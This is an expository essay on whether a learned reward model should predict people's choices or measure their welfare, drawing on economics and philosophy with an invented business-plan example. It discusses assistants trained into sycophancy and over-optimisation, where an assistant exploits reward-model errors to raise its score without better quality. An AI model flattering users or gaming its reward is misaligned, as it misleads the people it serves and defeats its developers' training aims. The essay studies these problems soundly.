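# What It Means for a Learned Reward Model to Be Correct: Choices or Welfare

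## Reward models and two meanings of "correct"

A reward model is a program that takes a request and an AI system's reply and returns a single number, higher for better replies. Some papers call it a preference model. Developers fit it to human judgements, usually records of which of two replies somebody picked, and then use its scores to train or steer another system, most often a chat assistant. The technique became popular because nobody can write a formula for a good poem or kind advice, but most people can choose between two attempts.

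A reward model can be correct in the sense that it predicts which reply people pick, or in the sense that its scores rise with how much a reply benefits the person who receives it. The reply people pick is often also the more beneficial one, as with code that runs or a recipe that works. But sometimes the two differ, and then a developer who wants a more accurate reward model has to decide whether it should predict choices or measure benefit.

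### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to get high scores from a reward model fitted to human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers start with a language model already trained to answer questions. They collect pairs of replies to the same request, and people mark the reply they prefer in each pair. The reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, learns from those marks to score replies. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The people who made the comparisons take no part in this last stage, where the reward model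 stands in for them.

Getting from picks to numbers takes a model of choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen over the other. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero does not mean "harmless" or "useless" or anything else on its own. To fit the model, developers adjust it until the recorded picks come out as probable as possible, which amounts to making this quantity small on average over all the comparisons:

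loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

The loss is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected reply outscores the chosen one by a wider margin.

One can treat the formula as a curve fitted to people's choices or as a theory of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a view of people as "noisily rational", in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with the value the person expects from it. On that view, the fitted scores measure what people value, and choices that depart from them are random errors. Anyone who only wants to predict choices can do without this theory, but reading a reward model's scores as a measure of benefit requires something like it, plus the further claim that what people value is good for them.

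### A weak business plan

The two readings of "correct" can differ widely. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for comments on a weak business plan. Reply A praises the plan's ambition and wishes the user luck. Reply B points out that the market is too small and the costs do not add up. A developer shows both replies to 100 people, and 80 choose A.

With only two replies there is only one thing to fit, the gap d = r(A) − r(B). Let P be the probability that the formula gives for that gap. The average loss is then

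−0.8 log P − 0.2 log(1 − P)

and it is smallest at P = 0.8, where d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. The loss at that point is 0.50. Equal scores would give 0.69, and a gap of 3, which exaggerates how much people agree, would give 0.65. A million further comparisons with the same split would leave the gap where it is.

Suppose that otherwise similar users had received either A or B, and that a year later those who received B were better off. Fewer of them had put their savings into a venture that could not work. The reward model correctly predicts that 80% of users choose A, but without any bug, it ranks A above B even though B benefits users more. It predicts individual choices with 80% accuracy, and no other scoring of these two replies could do better.

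The fitted gap also doesn't measure how consistent each person's choices are or how much the choice matters. The 80–20 split gives a gap of ln 4 whether it comes from 100 people who each waver, or from 80 who would always choose A and 20 who would always choose B. If 99 people in 100 pick the more neatly formatted of two otherwise identical replies, the gap is ln 99, about 4.6, which is more than three times the gap between A and B, even though the formatting hardly matters.

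Reply A is a case of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Telling someone that a sound plan is sound doesn't count, because the answer is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this distinction. In three public collections of human comparisons, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The same margin in the business-plan example is 60 points, which makes it an extreme case.

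### The choice standard and the welfare standard

A reward model is correct by the choice standard to the extent that it agrees with the choices people make or would make. It is correct by the welfare standard to the extent that its scores match how much an outcome benefits the person. The business-plan model meets the choice standard as well as any model could but completely fails the welfare standard.

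The distinction is older than chat assistants. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things an AI system might serve, including revealed preferences (a ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses) and the person's interest or well-being. He places informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, between these two. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of, and the welfare standard as stated here is neutral among their views.

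The words "or would make" let the choice standard include hypothetical choices. If the 100 people would have switched to B after seeing how things turned out, a defender of choices could agree that the fitted model was wrong because it recorded an uninformed choice. The more one idealises the chooser, the closer the two standards come, and they also become equally hard to check. A reward model can be tested against actual picks in an afternoon with a batch of fresh comparisons, but testing it against informed picks or benefit requires finding out what happened to people.

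### Predicting picks and training on scores

How much a wrong ranking matters depends on what it is used for. If a company wants to predict which of two replies its users will click, ranking A above B is correct regardless of how the users fare later. Once the company trains an assistant on the same scores, the ranking starts to determine which replies people receive.

The simplest way to steer a model with a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Suppose that, without this selection, the assistant writes a reply like A one time in ten and a reply like B otherwise. With four draws, the chance that at least one reply is flattering, and is therefore chosen, is 34%. With sixteen draws and the same reward model, it is 81%.

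RLHF builds a similar shift into the assistant itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, and a smaller weight on that penalty allows a larger shift. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(reward gap/weight). With a reward gap of ln 4, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by 4 and raises flattery from 10% of replies to 31%. A weight of one quarter multiplies them by 256 and raises flattery to 97%.

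Training can also reveal errors that forecasting would never expose. Lambert gives the example of assistants that learn to repeat rare fragments of text because the reward model was accidentally fitted to score them highly. People do not write such replies, so the error does not affect forecasts, but a learning algorithm that searches for high scores will find it. In this problem, called over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while quality, judged some other way, peaks and then declines. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised assistant earns higher scores even on new requests, but those scores do not reflect better quality. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, Lambert describes the underlying problem as a mismatch of objectives, since developers fit a reward model to classify preferences and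 then judge it by the assistant it produces.

More optimisation does not always bring more flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) optimised replies against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the scores rewarded several features at once, including truthfulness. The researchers then gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling with the resulting scores produced more truthful replies than sampling with the ordinary scores. The reward model therefore already contained at least some information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not reflect.

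### Where a gap can come from

When scores and benefit diverge, the reward model may be fitting the choices badly. The developer may have too few comparisons or too small a model. The choices may also be impossible to reproduce with one score per reply, as when most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. More data and better models help with some of these problems. A bad fit can also produce the right welfare ranking by luck. If people choose A over B but B benefits them more, a model that happens to score B higher fails the choice standard but ranks the two replies correctly by welfare.

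A model that fits people's choices well can still go wrong, because those choices may not reflect what people want. The user with the business plan may want above all a business that survives, but pick A because it reads smoothly, or because nothing on the screen shows which reply is right about the costs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many such errors are systematic. Random errors would average out over many comparisons, but the way a question is framed, for instance, pushes people in a consistent direction, and a larger sample only measures that push more precisely. It might help to ask differently, giving people more information or more time to think.

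Another user may know that B is right and still want the praise. That user's choice accurately reflects what they want, but what they want is not good for them. Gabriel argues that even people who are well informed and reason soundly can have aims that harm them. He adds, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had little tend to scale down what they want. For example, someone whom every bank has turned away may have stopped hoping for useful advice and ask only for encouragement.

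*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) groups many of these causes together, noting that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Separating them helps in judging a reward model, because which ones count as errors depends on the standard. Misfit is an error under both standards. Someone who believes in informed choice will also want to correct a misreport. Only under the welfare standard is it an error for a reward model to follow a well-informed but harmful want. The comparisons don't show which case applies, since 80 picks out of 100 look the same whether the people who made them were misled by smooth prose or knew exactly what they were choosing.

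### Whose choices, and when

The people who choose between answers are often not the people the assistant will serve. Some are paid annotators. Others are users of a company's product who see two answers side by side, or visitors to a public site such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote between anonymous models. Paid annotators may also have to follow written guidelines. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT annotators pages of guidance on how to rank replies for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Annotators who follow such guidance are at least partly applying the company's standard rather than reporting their own preferences. Lambert considers it an open question whether judgements made at work carry over to users at home.

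The difference shows up in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at requests in which the user makes a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, where agreement does damage. The more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection of reply comparisons by annotators in five countries. The two groups saw different examples and had different tasks, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of who was choosing. It does show that the human preference for flattery is not one fixed quantity. In the business-plan case, an annotator with no savings at risk and no pride in the plan might well pick B more readily than the plan's owner would.

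People normally judge a reply just after reading it, before they have acted on it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such single-session judgements favour whatever feels supportive at the time, even when it leaves the user worse off later. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, identify the underlying assumption that a user's immediate liking for a reply is good evidence that it will benefit them later. This assumption is harmless for a question about a capital city, but less safe for the business question, where the 80 people who chose A did so before any customer had seen the business.

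By 2026, human picks are only one source of feedback in training. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, a language model picks whichever of two replies fits them better, and those picks train a reward model. Developers also have AI judges score replies against rubrics, which list criteria for a particular request, and they can often check mathematics or code answers directly. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated data has little noise but more bias. That holds if the target is what people choose, but if the target is what benefits them, the 80 human picks in the example are heavily biased.

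Written principles let developers aim at welfare explicitly, by telling a judge to ask which reply would leave the user better off, but they don't guarantee that the aim is met. Denton and colleagues observe that these methods still mostly assess isolated replies rather than what happens to a person over months. Criteria that sound kind can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor flattery, and trained a small model on rubrics that stressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than under matching rubrics that played those values down.

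## The case for treating choices as the standard

Economists have judged people's welfare by their choices for well over half a century, and they have already had much of the argument now arising about reward models. Their theory, revealed preference, began with Paul Samuelson in 1938. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction that goods gave, which nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that used only prices, incomes and what people bought.

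### What consistency buys

Samuelson's central requirement was consistency, meaning that somebody who takes x when y is also on offer should not take y on another occasion when x is on offer. Suppose a user picks one reply from every pair among A, B and C, and one from all three, without breaking this rule. The picks from the pairs cannot form a cycle. If the user took A over B, B over C and C over A, any pick from all three would contradict one of those choices. Taking A, for instance, would contradict taking C over A. So the picks fit a single ranking, and the user always takes the highest-ranked reply on offer.

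Any numbers in the same order represent that ranking, and economists call such numbers a utility function. The user behaves as if maximising it. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking as well as 100, 2 and 1, so the sizes of the gaps mean nothing yet. Theorists give them meaning by using choices between gambles. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, one of several that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list, shows that if these choices are sufficiently orderly, they can be represented by numbers whose gaps are comparable.

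The theory is refutable in principle, since a single reversal violates its consistency requirement. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, grants that the requirement has "surprising cutting power" but doubts that anyone can test it cleanly in daily life. Someone who eats an apple today and a pear tomorrow may be inconsistent, like variety, or have changed their mind about apples. Sen guesses that, if polled, some economists would call the theory unfalsifiable, others falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and others patently false.

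In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended standard economic theory against colleagues who wanted to bring brain scans and psychological experiments into economics. They argue that an economic model is only about choices. An economist who assigns a shopper a utility function does not claim that the shopper calculates or feels anything, so a discovery about the brain cannot refute the model, though psychology may still inspire new ones. Gul and Pesendorfer also define welfare by choice, so calling x better for someone than y means only that the person would choose x over y. A reply, *How mindless is standard economics really?*, disputes their account of the discipline. It argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content goes beyond what any choice procedure could reveal.

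Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two defenses of judging welfare by choice. The first treats choices as evidence of what a person really wants. The second holds that choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". For a reward model, this means that if the 80 picks for the flattering reply A are evidence, better evidence could overturn them. But if they deserve respect simply as choices, nothing that happens to the users a year later counts against them.

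### What reward modelling took over

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert act and infers the reward the expert is pursuing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call revealed preference theory "similar in spirit" to it. They also explain that a record of what investors do under present rules isn't enough to forecast their response to a new tax on trades. For that, an analyst has to know what the investors want from trading. Developers who use RLHF have a similar need, because they want scores for replies that nobody has compared.

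Reward modelling relaxes Samuelson's rule, however. In the general version of the noisy choice model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. These models treat an occasional reversal as noise, whereas Samuelson would have treated it as a refutation.

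The drawback is that the fit produces scores even when no ranking could explain the choices. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 70% choose C over A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and they predict an even split on every pair. These choices would fail Samuelson's test, but a developer who looks only at the scores would see three equally good replies.

Reward models also depart from revealed preference theory by pooling people's rankings. The theory assigns a ranking to one person, whereas a reward model replaces the rankings of the 100 people in the business-plan example with a single gap in reward.

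### Three arguments, tried on the business plan

The most familiar argument for following choices is that people usually know their own situation best. In a later restatement of his position, Bernheim supports this by arguing that a person's view of how their life should go has priority because the life is their own, and that other people can only guess at their experience because it is private. Thoma (2020) credits the orthodox approach with humility for the same reason, since an economist who infers people's interests from their choices does not claim to know those interests better than they do.

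The owner of the weak business plan knows things that no developer knows, such as how much money they can afford to lose, or whether three friends have already criticized the plan harshly this week. Someone who has signed the lease and can't back out may be better off with encouragement. But the owner is not the best judge of the market's size. Bernheim separates judgements about outcomes that people care about for their own sake from judgements about the means to them. In his example, Norma must choose between two closed boxes, a red one holding apples and a yellow one holding pears. She picks the yellow one because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Nobody has grounds to correct her taste in fruit, but her choice of box rests on a false belief. Choosing between replies A and B is more like choosing a box than choosing a fruit, because the replies are means to the owner's aims. The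 owner's knowledge is therefore a reason to respect those aims, but it doesn't settle whether A serves them.

Training an assistant with a reward model doesn't mean deferring to individuals. The 20 people who chose B know their own lives as well as the other 80 do, yet an assistant trained on the pooled scores shifts towards A for everyone. If paid annotators made the comparisons, they knew nothing about the owner's finances. This argument favours letting each user choose between A and B over training on the average.

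The practical argument is that anyone can observe and check choices. Instead of asking whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich, Bernheim asks which she would choose, a question with a factual answer. A critic who doubts the 80% figure in the business-plan example can show both replies to another 100 people. If the true share is 80%, the new figure will fall between 72% and 88% more than 95% of the time.

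Bernheim thinks surveys of well-being offer no such check. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an external bag, report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that they now interpret the scale differently. In pilot surveys he ran with the economist James Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 out of 7, though such ratings were common for past moments. A founder whose shop has failed might likewise report an ordinary level of satisfaction.

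Still, surveys are not the only way to learn about benefit. A count of users who still had their savings a year later would be just as factual. Developers also often collect hypothetical choices, which economists distrust. An annotator makes such a choice when comparing two replies to a stranger's business plan. Bernheim notes that hypothetical choices correlate closely with real ones but have systematic biases, probably because so little depends on them.

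A developer who departs from choices also needs some other authority. Training an assistant to give reply B when 80 people in 100 prefer A could be called paternalistic. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* proposes a working presumption in favour of people's informed and unbiased judgements, and mentions that the selfish or malevolent motives of those who want to interfere could be used to strengthen it. Bernheim, more mildly, wonders whether economists who insist on judging everyone by their long-run interests are just "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". A developer who counts the lost savings but gives no weight to the satisfaction of having tried could be doing the same.

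Following people's choices is not neutral, though. A company may profit from flattery if flattered users come back more often. Developers exercise some authority when they override choices, but also when they decide who compares the replies, at what moment and with what else on the screen, since a different set-up might produce a different majority.

### Sen's objection

Sen objects to the inference from "she chose it" to "it was good for her". Revealed preference theorists say that a person who takes x and rejects y has revealed a preference for x, and they define the person's utility as a number that represents this preference. Consistent people then maximise their own utility by definition, whether each is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen argues that this approach presumes too little, because there are sources of information about welfare besides choice, and too much,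 because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which he says that economists use one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually do. He writes that someone "must be a bit of a fool" to have no use for the distinctions between these.

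*Rational Fools* contrasts two ways of departing from narrow self-interest. You act from sympathy when other people's suffering upsets you, so that helping them also relieves you, and from commitment when their suffering leaves you no worse off but you act to stop it because you think it is wrong. Commitment separates choice from welfare, because a person can knowingly choose the option that is worse for them. Sen concludes that a single ranking of preferences is not enough, and that a theory of choice needs rankings of rankings to describe someone who acts on one set of preferences and wishes they had another.

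Suppose the owner of the business plan promised a dying parent to reopen the family shop, and expects to lose money on it. The owner picks A because it will help them keep going. The choice is informed and considered, but a developer can learn very little from it about the owner's own benefit. Annotators who follow a company's guidelines against their own taste may also be acting from commitment.

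Sen's objection seriously weakens the claim that choices are evidence of welfare. Bernheim's version of the choice standard depends on that claim, since one of his premises is that people choose what they judge best for their own well-being. The objection weakens the view that choices have authority of their own much less. Someone who holds that view can say that an assistant should help the owner keep the promise, no matter how much worse off the owner is as a result.

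### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel tried to fix a different weakness, which is that people sometimes reverse their choices depending on the time of day, the order of a list or a number they have just seen. These reversals violate Samuelson's rule, and no single ranking fits all of the person's choices.

Their repair starts with how an analyst records a choice. Each record contains the set of options on offer, X, and the conditions of choosing, d. To separate the two, Bernheim and Rangel imagine handing the decision to somebody else. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. Being in a hurry belongs to the chooser, so it goes under conditions. Write C(X, d) for whatever the person is willing to choose from X under d. The ranking, which they call P*, is then:

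x P* y if, in every recorded situation where both x and y are on offer, y is not in C(X, d)

Option x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. One contrary choice leaves the pair unranked.

Suppose one user chooses among A, B and a third reply, C, which says only that the assistant cannot give business advice. In the quick condition the user picks immediately, and in the slow condition the user must wait ten minutes before picking. The same cost table appears beside the replies each time.

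| Replies on offer | Quick pick | Slow pick |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

The user never chooses C when A or B is available, so both rank above C. The user chooses A over B when deciding quickly and B over A when deciding slowly, so the ranking is incomplete and leaves A and B unordered.

The ranking can't be circular, however inconsistent the user's choices are. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, the user could never choose any of the three when all were available, yet they must choose one. The ranking also never places an option above one the user picked from the same set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs.

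A reward model instead ranks the same user's options according to how often each condition appears in the data. If nine in ten of the recorded comparisons between A and B are quick, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by ln 9, about 2.2. If nine in ten are slow, it puts B ahead by the same amount, and an equal mix gives a tie. The developer's sampling plan determines the score, even though the user is the same in each case. Bernheim and Rangel consider a rule of this sort, which follows what a person usually chooses and ignores the exceptions. They object that there are many ways to count how often a condition occurs, and that a rare condition may be the one in which people choose best.

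### Which choices to leave out

An analyst can rank A and B by counting only some of the user's choices, and the ranking will still rest entirely on choices the user made. Excluding the quick picks puts B above A, on the grounds that the user may have skipped the cost table when choosing quickly. If the analyst excludes the slow picks instead, A ranks above B. The reason could be that ten minutes of brooding may have made the user more timid than they want to be.

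The table of picks doesn't favour either explanation. Asking the user which picks should count doesn't settle the question, because the user has to answer in either the quick or the slow condition. The answer is therefore one more choice, and adding choices to the record can remove rankings but not create them. To let this answer override the other choices, the analyst must decide that it has a higher status. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about people who choose differently at different times: "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

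They reply that the extra judgement can be narrow, transparent and tested against evidence. They would exclude a choice when the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim later defined a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options and their consequences conflicts with information they had, and they would choose differently without that misunderstanding. The definition does not mention "true preferences", which Bernheim regards as a fiction. His example is the American tourist in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus. The tourist would thank anyone who pulled them back, and would not complain that their preferences had been thwarted.

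In the business plan example, a developer could wait until the user has made a quick pick, then ask what the cost table shows. If the user answers incorrectly, and picks B after reading the table properly, the developer has a reason, independent of their own view of risk, to discard the quick pick.

Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi applied this method to financial education. They offered people pairs of equivalent investments, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone valued the two differently and failed a test on compound interest, the researchers disregarded the valuation of the compound version and used the plain one as the benchmark. The lessons improved people's knowledge but did not make them better off on this measure, because behaviour responded to the motivational parts of the course and not to its substance.

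Bernheim holds other economists to the same standard of proof. A well-known study found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistakes. Bernheim objects that the shoppers, when surveyed, knew about the tax, so the researchers had not shown that anyone misunderstood the price. The same objection applies to a developer who declares that anyone who picks A must be confused. Where the evidence is unclear, Bernheim and Rangel would mark the choice as provisionally suspect and report the results with and without it.

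This answers the charge that excluding choices is arbitrary, though some judgement remains. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who treat odd choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have wanted with correct reasoning. It argues that they imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Bernheim avoids most of this criticism by asking only whether people understood their options. But an analyst must still decide which consequences a person has to understand, and Bernheim accepts that this means taking a stand on which aspects of experience contribute to well-being. For example, testing whether the user understood the cost table assumes that money matters here, and testing whether they understood how each reply would affect their resolve might exclude different picks.

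Some users will also pass every test and still choose A when they decide quickly and B when they decide slowly. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the two replies unranked. An ordinary reward model cannot do this because it gives each reply a single number, so it either ranks one reply higher or scores them equally, and equal scores predict that users will choose each reply half the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest utilities made of several numbers, or of ranges, which can leave two options unranked.

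## The case for treating welfare as the standard

People who hold the welfare standard want a reward model to score replies by how much good they do the user, whatever the user picks. If a user picks reply A in a hurry and reply B after ten minutes, those picks don't settle which reply is better for them, and B may still do them more good. Supporters of this standard argue from the reason people ask for advice. The owner of the business plan wants help with a business, and the reply can affect that business long after the owner has forgotten its wording.

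Anyone who treats welfare as the standard has to say what being better off consists of. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) sorts the answers into three families. On mental-state theories, people do well when they feel certain ways. On preference theories, they do well when they get what they prefer. On objective-list theories, they do well when they have certain goods, such as health or friendship, regardless of how they feel or what they prefer. The three can rank the same two options differently, so a developer who sets out to "predict welfare" still has to specify what the model should predict.

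### How life feels

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels at the time. They describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one normal and one that gives a painful shock. The patient never remembers the shock and so has no preference between the toasters, which means that a complete record of the patient's choices would make them look equally good.

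Memory also misleads people without amnesia. In one experiment, volunteers held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus some extra discomfort, but 22 of 32 volunteers chose it when asked which trial to repeat. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people remember roughly the average of the worst moment and the last moment, and almost ignore duration. Among colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital, the length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03 with their overall rating of it.

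The volunteers had felt both trials within the past half hour, and most still chose the one with more pain. This is evidence against trying to fix the choice standard by letting people live with both replies and then choose again.

To say what the volunteers should have minimised, Kahneman and colleagues set three requirements. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its value unchanged, a better feeling at any moment never lowers the value, and replacing one part with a better part always raises it. Together these imply that

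total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how the person feels at time t, and v rescales the feelings so that neutral stays at zero and a better feeling never counts for less. Dates don't matter, so misery next year weighs as much as pleasure tonight.

For the business plan, a correct reward model would have to predict how the owner would feel each day after each reply, then add up those feelings. B would usually score higher if A led to months of debt. But an owner who loved running the business for two years and wasn't very upset when it closed could be better off with A, even after losing the savings.

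Asking the owner afterwards might not recover this total. Suppose A leads to 190 days of worry at 4 on a ten-point scale, then 10 days at 1 while the owner settles the last debts. B leads to 10 days of disappointment at 6. The totals are 770 for A and 60 for B. If the owner's memory averaged the worst and last moments, A would score 2.5 and B would score 6, so the owner would remember A as milder. The experiments covered short episodes that never mixed pleasure with pain, and memories of a whole year may work differently. Still, hindsight feedback (a rating given after seeing the consequences of an answer) records what people remember, which may differ from what they experienced.

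Kahneman and colleagues offer the theory for cases where someone has already judged experience to be a relevant test, and they don't claim that feelings are all that matters.

### What a better-informed owner would want

The owner may care about things they will never experience, such as whether the shop still carries the family name after they die. Preference theories count these toward the owner's welfare, because a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred happens, even if the person never finds out.

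Most theorists do not count preferences that rest on mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Fumagalli quotes, looked to what people would prefer if they "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. The economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian use the term "normative preferences" for preferences that represent a person's actual interests rather than merely fit their behaviour.

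This is hard to apply to the business plan, because an owner with all the relevant information already knows that the market is too small and has no use for either reply. The philosopher Peter Railton's solution is to ask what the fully informed owner would want for the actual owner, who doesn't know yet. A correct reward model would have to predict that answer. The fully informed owner would probably want B, perhaps in gentler words, but might want A if the actual owner had signed a lease they couldn't escape.

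Some critics doubt that a person's fully informed counterpart would be similar enough to that person to speak for them. Someone who knew how every possible life would turn out might not care about shops. Fumagalli considers the demand for full information untenable and defends a milder requirement, that preferences rest on accurate information and considered judgement to a degree that depends on the decision. A developer could at least approximate this with Bernheim's check on whether people understood their options.

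Some owners would still pick A. If an owner knows the plan will fail and wants the praise anyway, then on this theory praise is what benefits them. Anyone who finds that hard to accept is relying on a different account of welfare.

### Goods that count whether or not anyone wants them

On an objective-list theory, a correct reward model would have to predict how each reply would affect the owner's health, friendships, financial security and knowledge. Reply B would improve the owner's understanding of the market even if they resented the advice and opened the shop anyway.

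The capability approach, developed by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Under this approach, the model would have to predict which options each reply leaves open. For example, an owner who loses their savings can no longer choose whether to open a different shop later.

Much of the support for these views comes from adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster compared people who stop wanting what they can't have with the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. The fox's wants change without his intending it, unlike those of someone who trains themselves to live simply. Sen and Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. If deprivation shrinks people's wants to fit what is available, a measure based on satisfied wants will show them doing well.

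People may stop wanting what they can't get, and more information doesn't fix this. Someone whom every bank has turned away may know all the facts about lending and still no longer want a loan. Experienced utility has a version of the same problem because feelings adapt too. A list of goods avoids it because the list doesn't change when the person's hopes shrink.

Adapting can also be sensible. An owner who reads B, gives up the shop and comes to enjoy a salaried job has adjusted to what is possible, and few people would call that a deformed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in what people value from illegitimate ones. The capability approach makes this distinction matter less by protecting options without requiring people to use them, but someone still has to decide which options to protect.

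Adaptation is a particular problem for reward models because the assistant can cause it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system which optimises for people's current preferences may shift those preferences. Suppose a year of flattering replies raised the share of users who choose A from 80% to 95%. A reward model fitted to the new choices would predict individual choices with 95% accuracy, up from 80%. By the choice standard the model would have improved, although the developer would have achieved this by changing the users, who might be worse off.

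### Choices as evidence of welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a middle position. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, since people don't always pursue their own interests and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, extends the rejection to preferences that are informed and rational. He nevertheless thinks that choices can be good evidence of welfare. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions:

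1. People have true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. Their choices aim at their own well-being.

The conditions often hold for a recipe. The cook knows what is in the kitchen, can tell a good dinner from a bad one, and wants to eat well. The second condition is doubtful for the business plan, because the owner of a weak plan may be overconfident, overly optimistic and myopic, all of which are among Hausman's examples of flaws that make preferences poor guides. The third fails for an owner who is keeping a promise to a dying parent. It also fails for every paid annotator, because someone comparing replies to a stranger's plan isn't choosing for their own well-being.

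Suppose that, before anyone picks, each of two replies is equally likely to be the more beneficial one. If majorities pick the more beneficial reply 90% of the time on a certain type of question, a majority pick makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of that reply. If they are right half the time, the pick carries no information. If they are right 30% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 against the reply they picked. The usual way of fitting a reward model gives a pick the same weight in all three cases. On Hausman's view, a developer should weight picks by how well the conditions hold, and for some questions should use other evidence instead.

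To check the conditions, the developer needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it, because people who disagree about theories of welfare can accept them. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well, including life satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When these measures disagree with choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to favor choices. Sarch (2015) adds that more work is needed to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough to serve as evidence.

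Both objections are fair, but they matter less here than in economics, where Hausman hoped to justify cost-benefit analysis. A developer doesn't need choices to be the best evidence of welfare. If users' picks favor A but the savings of otherwise similar users favor B, the developer has learned that picks may mislead on this kind of question.

### Paternalism

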